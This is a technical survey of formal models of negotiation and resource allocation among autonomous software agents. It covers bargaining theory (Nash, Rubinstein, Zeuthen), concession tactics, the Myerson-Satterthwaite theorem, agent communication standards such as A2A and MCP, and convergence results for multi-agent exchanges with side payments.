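# Formal models of negotiation and agreement over resources among autonomous agents

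## Agents, resources and what it means to agree

Automated negotiation, a field of artificial intelligence and computer science, studies programs that exchange messages to settle who gets which resources and who carries out which tasks. These programs, called agents, often act for different owners with different interests. The resources may be processor time, storage, network capacity, observation time on a shared satellite, or goods bought and sold online. The field takes its measures of a good outcome from welfare economics, its account of bargaining from game theory, and much of its notation for agreements from logic. Many of the newest agents run on large language models, and the same basic definitions apply to them.

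### The basic model

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts to pursue designated objectives. Formal models of negotiation leave out most of this. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) uses only a finite set of agents, a finite set of resources and a number for how much each agent values each bundle of resources. The resources are indivisible, and agents cannot share them. An allocation assigns every resource to exactly one agent, so n agents and m distinct resources have nᵐ possible allocations, or 27 for three agents and three resources.

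Agents move from one allocation to another by an exchange. *A Logic for Policy Based Resource Exchanges in Multiagent Systems* (Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues, 2024) defines an exchange as a collection of transfers that happen in a single step, where each transfer passes one resource from one agent to another. No agent may give away more than it holds when the step begins, so it cannot pass on something it receives in the same step. Each agent's new holdings must also equal its old holdings plus what it received minus what it gave away, so that no resource appears or vanishes.

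An agent's utility function assigns a real number to every bundle, or set, of resources. This number is the bundle's utility, meaning its value to the agent, and it need not equal the sum of the utilities of the individual resources. Endriss and colleagues give an example of an agent for whom two resources are worth 2 and 3 separately but 7 together. If the values always add up, the utility function is additive. Saying that an agent "wants" something means that its utility function assigns that thing a higher number, which reflects the owner's preference only as accurately as the owner has encoded it.

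An agreement is an exchange, or a set of promises, that every party has accepted. Acceptance does not guarantee benefit, since a program with a badly written decision rule can accept terms that cost its owner money. Ceragioli and colleagues use separate terms for acceptance and benefit. An "agreement" satisfies the conditions that each participant set in advance, while a "deal" leaves no member of the group concerned worse off.

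### Three traders and three fruits

A small example from the same paper shows most of what makes agreement hard. Alice holds a kiwi and wants a lemon. Bob holds a mandarin and wants a kiwi. Carl holds a lemon and wants a mandarin. Suppose that each agent values the fruit it starts with at 1, the fruit it wants at 2 and the third fruit at 0, and that values add up. Total utility at the start is then 3.

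No swap between two agents benefits both. If Alice and Bob swap, Bob gets the kiwi and rises to 2, but Alice gets the mandarin and falls to 0. The same problem arises with the other two pairs. All three agents gain from a cycle in which Alice gives the kiwi to Bob, Bob gives the mandarin to Carl, and Carl gives the lemon to Alice. Everyone ends with 2, and the total doubles to 6.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Carl | Total |
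|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Alice and Bob swap | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alice and Carl swap | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Bob and Carl swap | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Three-way exchange | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Alice holds kiwi and lemon, Carl holds the mandarin | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Six is also the highest total possible, because the cycle gives each fruit to the agent that values it most. But no agent in the cycle receives anything from the agent it gives its fruit to, so a program that looks only for two agents who want each other's fruit will find none and leave the total at 3.

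With money, Alice could sell Bob the kiwi. He gains 2 from it and she loses 1 by giving it up, so any price between 1 and 2 leaves both better off without involving Carl. A transfer of money or utility that accompanies an exchange is called a side payment. The three-way exchange is necessary only where agents cannot make side payments or the rules forbid them.

### Judging an outcome

An agent deciding whether to accept an offer would naturally compare it with its outside option, which is what it gets if negotiation fails. For each of the three fruit traders this is 1, the value of keeping what they have. If a market stall offered lemons for kiwis, Alice's outside option would rise to 2, and the cycle would be no better for Alice than trading with the stall.

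An agreement is individually rational if it leaves no participant worse off than they would be without it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, write the condition as vᵢ(outcome) ≥ vᵢ(no deal) for every agent i. Endriss and colleagues use a stricter version, in which each agent whose holdings change must end up better off after side payments. The weaker condition is the usual one in bargaining theory. In the fruit example, even the weaker condition rules out all but two of the 27 allocations, because only the starting one and the result of the three-way exchange give every agent a value of at least 1.

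Individual rationality protects each participant but does not exclude waste, since doing nothing always satisfies it. Pareto efficiency excludes waste by requiring that no other allocation make some agent better off without making another worse off. The starting allocation is not Pareto efficient, because the cycle makes everyone better off. The allocation in the last row of the table is Pareto efficient. Alice can only reach 3 by holding both the kiwi and the lemon, so any change that helps Bob must hurt Alice or Carl. Yet Bob has lost everything and would never have agreed to this allocation, so Pareto efficiency does not guarantee fairness or consent.

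In the multi-agent literature, social welfare most often means the sum of all agents' utilities. Albayaydh and Zhao turn it into a score by dividing the sum achieved by the highest sum possible. The starting allocation scores 3/6 and the lopsided one 5/6. Adding utilities assumes that one unit means the same for every agent. If Carl's owner had written the same preferences on a scale ten times as large, Carl's utility would dominate the sum, but the set of Pareto efficient allocations would not change.

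Welfare can also be measured by the utility of the worst-off agent alone. This egalitarian measure gives the lopsided allocation 0 and the cycle 2. Endriss and colleagues regard the choice of measure as a design decision that depends on the application. They consider an egalitarian measure suitable for an earth observation satellite that several owners paid for jointly, because each owner expects a fair share. For online commerce among strangers, they prefer the sum because it reflects the overall profit.

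### Protocol and strategy

Negotiating agents need a protocol, a set of public rules for who may send which message when and what each message counts as. A strategy is an agent's private rule for choosing among the moves the protocol allows. Bartolini, Preist and Jennings illustrate the difference with an English auction, in which buyers may bid at any time and a bid is valid only if it exceeds the current highest. All bidders must know these rules. Each bidder decides privately how high to go, and the others learn about this only from the bids.

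A protocol for the fruit traders might let any agent propose an exchange and make it binding once every agent named in it has accepted. Alice could then propose the cycle immediately, wait, or pretend to be fond of the kiwi in the hope that someone adds a payment. A system designer cannot prevent Alice from waiting or pretending, because each owner writes its own agent's strategy. The designer can only choose a protocol under which such tactics do little harm.

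Private utilities limit the guarantees of the simpler models. Endriss and colleagues assume that agents will carry out any exchange that benefits all of them, but point out that this assumption can fail. If utilities are private, an agent may understate its interest to get a better price, and the others may then never discover that a good exchange was available.

In *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, Mohammad describes two dominant directions in recent research. One designs better strategies for a single simple protocol, in which the parties take turns making offers. The other designs new protocols in which a mediator helps to find the outcome, and these require a third party that all the negotiators trust.

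### From the Contract Net to strangers' machines

The best-known early protocol is the Contract Net, which Smith (1980) described in *The Contract Net Protocol*. He designed it for a network of computers that work on one problem together, and tested it in simulation. A node with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and announces it. Other nodes submit bids, and the manager awards a contract to the bidder or bidders it finds most suitable. The roles are temporary. A contractor can split its task and manage the parts, and a node can manage one task while it is a contractor for another.

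Smith's worked example comes from a sensor network that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 broadcasts a signal-collection task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet (having a sensor and being located in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors. Node 25 awards it the contract and names the two sensors it is to use. Managers look for contractors spread well over the area, while contractors look for the nearest manager. Because each side selects the other, both criteria affect the assignment. Smith called this negotiation because it needs no central controller, information flows in both directions, each side evaluates that information from its own perspective, and both sides have to choose.

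Smith's model has no conflict of interest. Its nodes cooperate, and the bids in the example contain sensors and positions but no prices. Bids are binding, so a node that wins several contracts must queue them, while a manager can end a contract with a single message. If a contractor fails, the manager detects the failure and announces the task again. A "contract" here is an assignment of work with no penalty for breaking it, since a penalty is hardly needed among machines with a common purpose.

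Researchers paid more attention to self-interest as they began to consider machines with different owners. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Rules of Encounter*, applied game theory to the design of protocols for these machines, and summarised their approach in a magazine article, *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*. They asked which public conventions would lead to good results when every designer builds an agent to serve their own side. In the same decade, Munindar Singh proposed basing the meaning of agents' messages on commitments, public promises from one agent to another, so that an observer could judge compliance without seeing an agent's inner workings.

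The standard message languages KQML and FIPA-ACL appeared in the 1990s. They labelled each message with the act it performed, such as a query or a request, and FIPA-ACL defined those acts in formal logic. Yuan and colleagues attribute the languages' limited success to rigidity and dependence on hand-built vocabularies.

### What A2A and MCP specify

Two standards now dominate communication for language-model agents. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside systems. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), its latest version dates from 28 July 2026. The official specification defines a message format and three things a server can offer: data, prompt templates, and tools, which are functions the model can run. Its "capability negotiation" concerns which technical features both sides support.

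Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is a standard for communication between agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An agent card describes an agent's skills and how to reach it; a task is a unit of work with a recorded state; a message carries text, files or structured data; and an artifact is whatever the task produced. Neither agent can see the other's tools, memory or plans. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the standard. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but there the agents negotiate the form of their interaction, whether text, files or structured data.

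Alice could therefore send Bob an offer over A2A, and Bob could answer "accepted". The core standard has no object for an offer, a price or an obligation, so it has no rule for whether that answer binds Bob. Its core operations send messages and start, follow or cancel individual tasks. The fruit cycle needs three tasks to take effect together or not at all, and none of these operations can ensure that. Albayaydh and Zhao say the two standards specify "transport and discovery, not strategic correctness", meaning that neither guarantees an efficient or individually rational result.

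Some designers have added what is missing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution, although the A2A specification defines neither as such. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) describe a restaurant's agent that gets quotes from suppliers' agents over A2A, then uses a second protocol to structure the checkout and a third to prove that someone authorised the payment. These extensions settle how to record a purchase, but whether the restaurant paid a sensible price still depends on the agents.

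Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, distinguish between what a specification encodes and what it can only transport. A2A can carry almost any message as content, but the programs at either end have to interpret it themselves and may do so differently. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols and found mature support for delivering and formatting messages but little for clarifying them. In their example, an instruction to book a flight to Springfield arrives intact but does not specify whether the city is in Illinois or Massachusetts.

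### Four questions about an agreement

Even with perfect delivery and a shared vocabulary, the fruit traders would face four further problems, each with its own body of theory.

If the agents can trade only fruit, just one improvement is acceptable to all three. Once Bob can pay Alice for the kiwi, both would accept any price between 1 and 2, but they disagree about which is best. Bargaining theory studies how agents settle such disagreements and how they should settle them.

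Each trader gives only on condition of receiving something, and each condition depends on someone else's. A usable record of the agreement must therefore specify whether Alice owes Bob the kiwi as soon as the deal is accepted or only after Carl's lemon arrives. Two notations for this are commitments and exchange policies. In an exchange policy, an agent states in advance what it will give and what it requires in return.

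Checking whether agents have complied with an agreement depends on who can observe which events. If Alice agrees to send Bob a kiwi and none arrives, Bob can't tell whether she failed to send it or the carrier lost it. The same dependence applies whether designers examine a protocol's possible runs before anyone uses it or monitor a single run as it unfolds.

If the three fruits travel separately, Alice can break the agreement by taking Carl's lemon and keeping the kiwi. She then has 3 instead of 2, and Bob, who has already sent off the mandarin, has nothing (last row of the table). Bob and Carl have the same temptation when their turn comes. A trusted third party could remove it by collecting all three fruits before releasing any of them. A penalty worth more than 1 would also work, provided that Alice expected it to be enforced.

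## Bargaining theory and negotiation protocols

Every price between 1 and 2 for Alice's kiwi is individually rational and Pareto efficient, so neither criterion helps her and Bob choose one. Bargaining theorists have tried to narrow the range by asking which properties a reasonable settlement should have, and by working out what rational agents would do under fixed rules for making offers. Under certain conditions, both methods lead to the same settlement.

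### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) started from the properties that a solution should have. He defined a bargaining problem by the pairs of utilities that two bargainers can reach together and the pair they get if they fail to agree (their outside options). Bargainers can also agree on a lottery between two deals, so any point on the straight line between two reachable pairs is reachable.

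A solution must then meet four requirements. It must be Pareto efficient. If the bargainers' positions are interchangeable, both must gain equally (symmetry). Multiplying one bargainer's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must leave the chosen deal unchanged (scale invariance). And removing deals that the bargainers would not have chosen must not alter their choice (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Only one rule meets all four, which is to choose the deal that maximises

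(u₁ − o₁) × (u₂ − o₂),

where u is an agent's utility from the deal and o is its outside option, and neither agent may end up below its outside option.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the deal with the highest product gives each bargainer a gain of exactly 1. No reachable pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All reachable pairs therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the bargainers and has one side on the line where gains add up to 2. If the whole square were reachable, efficiency and symmetry would make (1, 1) the solution. Restricting the square to the reachable pairs removes only deals that the bargainers would not have chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

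Suppose two agents must divide 100 hours of processor time and 100 gigabytes of storage, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Agent 1 values an hour at 2 and a gigabyte at 1, while agent 2 values an hour at 1 and a gigabyte at 2. An even split is worth 150 to each. If agent 1 takes all the hours and agent 2 all the storage, each gets 200, and the product of their gains rises from 22,500 to its maximum of 40,000. Giving agent 1 y gigabytes as well would make the product (200 + y)(200 − 2y), which falls as y grows, and giving agent 2 some of the hours would lower it in the same way.

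If one owner writes its preferences on a larger scale, every product grows by the same factor, so the same deal still has the highest product, whereas the deal with the highest sum can change. Outside options can change which deal has the highest product. If agent 1 could get 150 from someone else, the product would become (50 + y)(200 − 2y), which is highest at y = 25. Agent 1 would then receive 225 and agent 2 only 150, even though agent 1 never takes the other offer.

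In Nash's example of how money changes a bargain, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects. In the solution without money, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so handing it over lowers the total, but Bill loses the least utility by compensating Jack this way. With money, they would leave the ball with Bill, raise the combined gain from 17 to 18 and each gain 9.

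Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of the four axioms. A bargainer who loses the chance of a very good deal arguably has a weaker claim, even if nobody expected that deal to happen. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also singles out one solution. Under their rule, each side receives the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the division of hours and storage, this again gives 200 each. But if agent 1 has the outside offer of 150, it gets about 236 and agent 2 about 129, compared with 225 and 150 under Nash's rule. A designer who builds either rule into a mediator program therefore makes a judgement about fairness.

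Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. If agent 2 cannot check agent 1's claims, agent 1 can invent an outside offer and gain an extra 25.

### Alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses a game that includes the offers, refusals and delays missing from Nash's theory. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses. After a refusal, player 2 makes a proposal, and the players continue to alternate until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's share by a discount factor below 1, d₁ for player 1 and d₂ for player 2.

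If players could rely on empty threats, almost any division could result. For example, player 2 might threaten to refuse anything under 90% of the pie, and player 1 would believe this and give in. Rubinstein excluded such bluffs by looking for a perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's from every point in the game onwards, including points they never reach.

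Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 can refuse and get y a round later, which is worth d₂y now. Player 1 has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so 1 − x = d₂y. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 1 − y = d₁x. Replacing y in the first equation by 1 − d₁x gives x = 1 − d₂ + d₁d₂x, and therefore

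x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

With d₁ = 0.9 and d₂ = 0.8, player 1 keeps 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and player 2 accepts the remaining 0.29 immediately. Player 1 gets the larger share mainly because player 2 discounts future payoffs more heavily. Proposing first also helps player 1, since player 2 would get 0.36 if the order were reversed.

This derivation assumes that each player makes the same proposal every time. Rasmusen (2001) recommends John Sutton's later proof that no other perfect equilibrium exists because it is easier than Rubinstein's own. Sutton's proof applies the same two steps to the highest and the lowest share that player 1 could get as proposer in any perfect equilibrium. The highest is no more than x and the lowest is no less than x, so both equal x. The division depends heavily on how delay reduces each player's payoff. Rubinstein found that if each player loses a fixed amount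 per round instead of a percentage, player 1 takes the whole pie when it loses less per round than player 2. When it loses more, it gets only the amount that player 2 loses in one round.

The advantage of moving first shrinks as offers come faster. If the players could make ten offers in the time that one took before, their discount factors per round would rise to about 0.99 and 0.98. Player 1 would get 0.683 by moving first and 0.676 by moving second, compared with 0.714 and 0.643 in the slower game. As the time between offers approaches zero, player 1's share approaches 0.68 whoever starts. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proved that this limit is Nash's solution, provided that the utilities reflect the players' incentive to settle. In the limit, equally patient players divide the pie in half. For the unequal pair above, the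 limit maximises x^0.68 × (1 − x)^0.32, which is Nash's product when each player's utility function includes their patience.

They proved the same for a second game, in which the players hurry because negotiations might break down after any refusal. In that game, the outside options in Nash's formula are what the players get after a breakdown. Where delay is the only pressure, the formula should use what they receive while they are still negotiating. These amounts can differ widely, for example if an agent has a good alternative supplier but loses money every day it goes without supplies.

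Rubinstein's players know both discount factors, and their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows this, and so on. People do not behave quite like this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which used unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness affected the results as well as rationality, and that the model fitted the data best when it included a bias towards refusing unequal offers. Software agents add another complication, because their owners can set their patience separately from the real cost of delay, as Liang and Xu (2026) point out for language-model agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. If player 2's owner makes its agent act as though d₂ were 0.9, and player 1 believes it, player 2's share rises from 0.29 to 0.47.

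Acceptance also has to be binding. If player 2 could take its 0.29 and then reopen the talks, player 1 could not treat the division as final, and the calculation above would no longer describe the game. Other rule changes also have large effects. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both players publicly commit to a minimum share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. The advantage then passes to the player who moves second. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on how they treat each other. If the players are patient enough, the game can then have many equilibria, some with long delays, even though both players are fully rational and have complete information.

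### Conceding step by step

In Rubinstein's equilibrium the first offer is accepted at once, which doesn't look much like haggling. The monotonic concession protocol is closer to the familiar pattern of two sides starting far apart and giving ground. Rosenschein and Zlotkin coined its name and that of the Zeuthen strategy, which agents often use with it, although Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, notes that the ideas are older. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, sets out the rules for two agents:

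1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time. In the first round they may propose anything.
2. If one agent values the other's proposal at least as highly as its own, they have an agreement. If this holds for both, a coin toss decides between the two proposals.
3. Otherwise a new round begins, in which each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes by proposing something that the other agent values more.
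4. If neither concedes, the negotiation fails and both get the conflict deal, which has utility 0.

With a finite number of possible deals, no agent can go on conceding forever, so the process always ends. The protocol leaves open who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen's answer was the agent with less to lose from giving in, relative to what it would lose in a breakdown. Writing xᵢ for agent i's current proposal and xⱼ for the other's, agent i's willingness to risk conflict is

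Zᵢ = (uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(xⱼ)) / uᵢ(xᵢ).

The agent with the lower value of Z concedes, by enough that the other must concede next. If the values are equal, both concede. John Harsanyi later gave a reason for using this ratio. Agent 1 can accept agent 2's proposal for certain, or insist on its own and risk that agent 2 refuses with probability p. Insisting is better only if (1 − p) × u₁(x₁) exceeds u₁(x₂), which means p must be below Z₁. An agent's Z is therefore the highest probability of breakdown it would tolerate.

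In the example of dividing hours and storage, agent 1 opens by asking for all the hours and 60 gigabytes, and agent 2 asks for all the storage and 40 hours. They move in steps of 10 units, and whoever concedes gives up just enough to leave the other with the lower Z. Each pair in the table shows the value of a proposal to agent 1 and agent 2.

| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Z₁ | Z₂ | Concedes next |
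|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260, 80 | 120, 240 | 0.54 | 0.67 | Agent 1 |
| 2 | 230, 140 | 120, 240 | 0.48 | 0.42 | Agent 2 |
| 3 | 230, 140 | 160, 220 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Agent 1 |
| 4 | 210, 180 | 160, 220 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Agent 2 |
| 5 | 210, 180 | 200, 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Agent 1 |
| 6 | 200, 200 | 200, 200 | – | – | Agreement |

The agents arrive at Nash's solution because Z₁ ≤ Z₂ is equivalent to u₁(x₁)u₂(x₁) ≤ u₁(x₂)u₂(x₂). The agent whose proposal has the lower product of utilities therefore always concedes, and the agents eventually agree on the deal with the highest product.

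The strategy has a weakness at the last step. If the two values of Z are equal then, both agents are supposed to concede, but one can do better by refusing while the other concedes. If both refuse, the negotiation fails. Endriss describes a one-step protocol that removes this problem. Each agent makes a single proposal and the proposal with the higher product wins, so an agent does best by proposing its own favourite among the deals with the highest product. He keeps to the slower protocol because it resembles natural negotiation. He also shows that with more than two agents it is no longer obvious what counts as a concession. If an agent only has to improve its offer for one opponent, it can alternate between two proposals that please different opponents, and the negotiation may never end.

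Both protocols require knowledge of the agents' utilities. The one-step protocol uses the products of these utilities, and the monotonic one defines a concession by what the other agent values. If agent 2 misreports its preferences, agent 1 can't tell a real concession from a worthless one.

### Tactics for agents with little information

In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings assumed that an agent knows nothing about its opponent's preferences, deadline or method of reasoning, and does not even know whether a deal is possible. Their model came out of a project for British Telecom in which agents representing departments negotiated over the work needed to quote a customer a price for a network. The terms included price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the agreement. An agent scores an offer by taking a weighted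 sum of its scores for the separate terms. It accepts if the offer scores at least as well as the counter-offer it was about to send.

Most of the model concerns how to generate that counter-offer. A time-dependent tactic moves from the opening offer to the agent's limit as the deadline T approaches. For a buyer who will pay between a minimum and a maximum price, the offer at time t is

min + α(t) × (max − min), where α(t) = k + (1 − k)(t/T)^(1/β).

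The constant k sets the opening offer and β sets the shape of the curve. If β is below 1, the agent concedes very little until near the deadline. This is called a Boulware tactic, after a General Electric executive known for making take-it-or-leave-it offers to unions. If β is above 1, the agent is a Conceder and makes most of its concessions early. For example, a buyer with a range of £10 to £20 who opens at £10 will, halfway to the deadline, offer £10.31 if β = 0.2, £15 if β = 1 and £18.71 if β = 5.

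Resource-dependent tactics use similar curves but replace time with another resource, such as the number of agents still negotiating. A buyer with many potential suppliers is under less pressure to concede to any one of them. Imitative tactics copy the opponent, either in percentages, in absolute amounts or as an average over several rounds. In an example from a companion paper, *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, a buyer raises its offer from £10 to £12, and the seller responds by lowering its price from £25 to £23. An agent can also mix tactics. If a time-dependent tactic gives a price of £24 and the seller weights it three times as heavily as the imitative tactic's £23, the seller asks for £23.75. The weights can change during the negotiation, for instance from Boulware towards Conceder as time runs out.

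Sierra and colleagues proved that two time-dependent agents with the same deadline and overlapping price ranges will always reach a deal. Two agents that imitate each other might exchange offers forever unless they have a time limit.

The experiments pitted nine groups of tactics against one another in 200 randomly generated settings, with one buyer and one seller negotiating only the price. Faratin and colleagues had expected Boulware agents to do best when there was plenty of time. They got good prices when they made a deal, but they made far fewer deals, and agents that conceded at a steady rate did better on average. Boulware agents also sent the most messages, and they did worse than Conceders when each message carried a charge.

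Buyers also did better than sellers at first, for two reasons that had little to do with skill. Imitating the other side's percentage concessions favours the buyer, whose offers are lower. If the buyer goes from £10 to £12, a seller at £25 who copies the proportion comes down by more than £4. The buyer also always made the first offer. When the experimenters removed the imitators and chose the first bidder at random, the two sides did equally well.

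How much an agent should concede also depends on its outside option. In *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) reason that an agent with a good alternative loses less if the negotiation fails, so it can hold out for more, and they develop a concession strategy based on this.

Since 2010 researchers have entered their strategies in the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, where programs by different designers negotiate against each other. Albayaydh and Zhao modelled their benchmark on it, replacing the hand-coded strategies with language models. Vaccaro and colleagues also used language models in a separate open competition that they reported in 2026. According to Liang and Xu, 286 people wrote prompts for its agents, which conducted 182,812 negotiations. These contests show which strategies do well against a particular set of opponents, and a different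 set can produce a different winner.

### The cost of private valuations

Better tactics can't recover all the gains from trade when each side keeps its valuation to itself. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows its own valuation but only the probability distribution of the other's. The valuations are independent, and their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. A mechanism is any set of rules that turns the parties' messages into a decision to trade and a price. The theorem is that no mechanism can satisfy all of the following conditions:

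- reporting one's true valuation is the best choice if the other side does so too (incentive compatibility);
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the trade has to put in money;
- trade happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The first condition is less restrictive than it looks. Whatever tactics two agents use in equilibrium, a mediator program could play them on the agents' behalf, based on the valuations they report, and the agents would have no reason to lie to it. The theorem therefore also covers alternating offers, monotonic concession and free-form chat.

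Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One way to obtain honest reports is to charge the buyer c and pay the seller v whenever v exceeds c. Neither agent's report then affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But someone has to cover the difference, v − c, which equals the entire gain from the trade. No efficient and voluntary mechanism for this example has a smaller average subsidy.

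Without a subsidy, the best mechanism allows trade only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. Agents can get this result by submitting sealed prices and trading halfway between them if the bid is at least as high as the ask. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids ⅔v + 1/12 and the seller asks for ⅔c + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then bids 0.62 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 asks for 0.65, so they don't trade, even though they would gain 0.2 between them. The average gain per meeting is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 they would get if every worthwhile trade took place. Trade happens in only 9/32 of meetings instead of half, but the lost trades are those with gains below 1/4.

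The overlap between the two ranges is essential, because if everyone knew that a kiwi is worth no more than 1 to Alice and at least 2 to Bob, a fixed price of 1.50 would always work. Adding traders also helps, and in numerical examples a double auction with six traders on each side captures almost all the gains. For a single pair, the best mechanism is usually complicated, but Brustle, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Approximating Gains from Trade in Two-sided Markets via Simple Mechanisms*, designed simpler ones that come reasonably close to it. The problem also arises in negotiations over several items at once, and Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, gives patent portfolios and labour contracts as examples.

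The theorem also assumes that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that an extra pound is worth the same to an agent however much money it has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assumed that people want the good more as they become richer. They found that efficient trade is then possible if the traders' utilities don't depend too strongly on their private information. This result is of little help to most negotiating programs, because an agent told to maximise profit has quasi-linear utility.

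## Reaching a good allocation through a series of exchanges

When many agents hold many resources, a single bargain rarely settles the whole allocation. An auctioneer program could collect bids for bundles of resources and compute the best allocation centrally. Alternatively, agents can start with the resources they hold and keep making exchanges that benefit everyone involved until no such exchange is left. Because no planner directs these exchanges, it is not obvious that the final allocation will be good.

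*Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (Dunne, 2005) describes a minimal protocol of this kind, in which one agent offers to buy or sell a single resource at a stated price and the other accepts or rejects. Agents judge each offer only by its immediate effect. Dunne explains that they do so because they can't be sure later exchanges will make up for a loss now, and because they may lack the computing power to look many exchanges ahead.

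### Contract types

In 1998 Tuomas Sandholm studied self-interested agents that reallocate tasks among themselves, and sorted their exchanges, which he called contracts, by form. Endriss and colleagues adopt his classification for resources:

- In a one-item contract, a single resource passes from one agent to another, as in the Contract Net.
- In a cluster contract, one agent passes several resources to another.
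- In a swap, two agents give each other one resource.
- In a multi-agent contract, any number of agents take part, and each passes at most one resource to each of the others.

Any type of exchange can include side payments. Agents limited to one type can reach an allocation that they could improve only with another type. Suppose agent 1 holds two resources that it values at 2 and 3 separately but at 7 together, while agent 2 values either one at 3 and the pair at 8. If agent 1 sells one resource, it loses at least 4 in value and agent 2 gains only 3, so no price benefits both. Selling the pair for 7.50 benefits both.

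Sandholm found that agents can get stuck even when all four types are allowed. Suppose agent 1 holds resources a and b, and agent 2 holds c. Agent 1 values c alone at 1 and every other bundle at 0. Agent 2 values c alone at 1, a and b together at 1, and every other bundle at 0. Total utility is 1 at the start and would be 2 if agent 1 traded a and b for c. This two-for-one trade belongs to none of the four types, and every other change lowers the total to 0. Sandholm therefore added a combined type, which lets any number of agents move any number of resources in one step. With this type, agents always reach the best allocation.

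### Why side payments prevent dead ends

Endriss and colleagues derive this result from the lemma that an exchange raises social welfare exactly when some set of side payments makes it individually rational in their stricter sense.

One half of the proof is addition. If each participant's gain in utility exceeds what it pays, then the sum of the gains exceeds the sum of the payments. Payments only move money between agents, so they sum to zero, and social welfare must have risen. For the other half, suppose that an exchange takes n agents from allocation A to allocation A′ and raises social welfare by W. Let each agent i pay

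p(i) = uᵢ(A′) − uᵢ(A) − W/n,

where a negative payment means that the agent receives money. These payments sum to zero and leave every agent better off by W/n.

When Alice sells Bob the kiwi, welfare rises by 1. Under the formula, Bob pays 1.67, Alice receives 1.33, and Carl receives 0.33 even though he takes no part in the sale. The lemma requires only that suitable payments exist, so Alice and Bob could equally well agree on a price of 1.50 and pay Carl nothing.

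The convergence theorem follows from the lemma. Every individually rational exchange raises social welfare, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation. Since there are finitely many allocations, they must eventually stop. If they stopped at an allocation with less than the maximum welfare, moving to the best allocation would raise welfare. By the lemma, suitable payments would make that exchange acceptable to everyone, so the agents would not have stopped.

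The agents can reach the optimum because a combined exchange can move everything at once. The theorem proves the stronger result that every sequence of individually rational exchanges leads there, however badly the agents chose the early ones. They never have to undo an exchange at a loss, and if they run out of time, total utility is still higher than when they began. Porello and Endriss express the same framework as a set of logical formulas in *Modelling Multilateral Negotiation in Linear Logic*.

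### Exchanges that nothing else can replace

The two-for-one trade is an instance of a general construction. For any exchange from A to A′, preferences can be chosen so that every agent values its bundle in A′ at 1. Every agent also values its bundle in A at 1, except for one agent whose bundle changes. All other bundles are worth 0. With n agents, the values total n in A′ and n − 1 in A. No other allocation totals more than n − 1, so agents who start at A can improve the total only by making exactly that exchange. Endriss and colleagues use this to prove that almost every exchange is necessary for some preferences. The result holds even if agents only distinguish good bundles from bad ones, as here, or if extra resources never lower a bundle's value.

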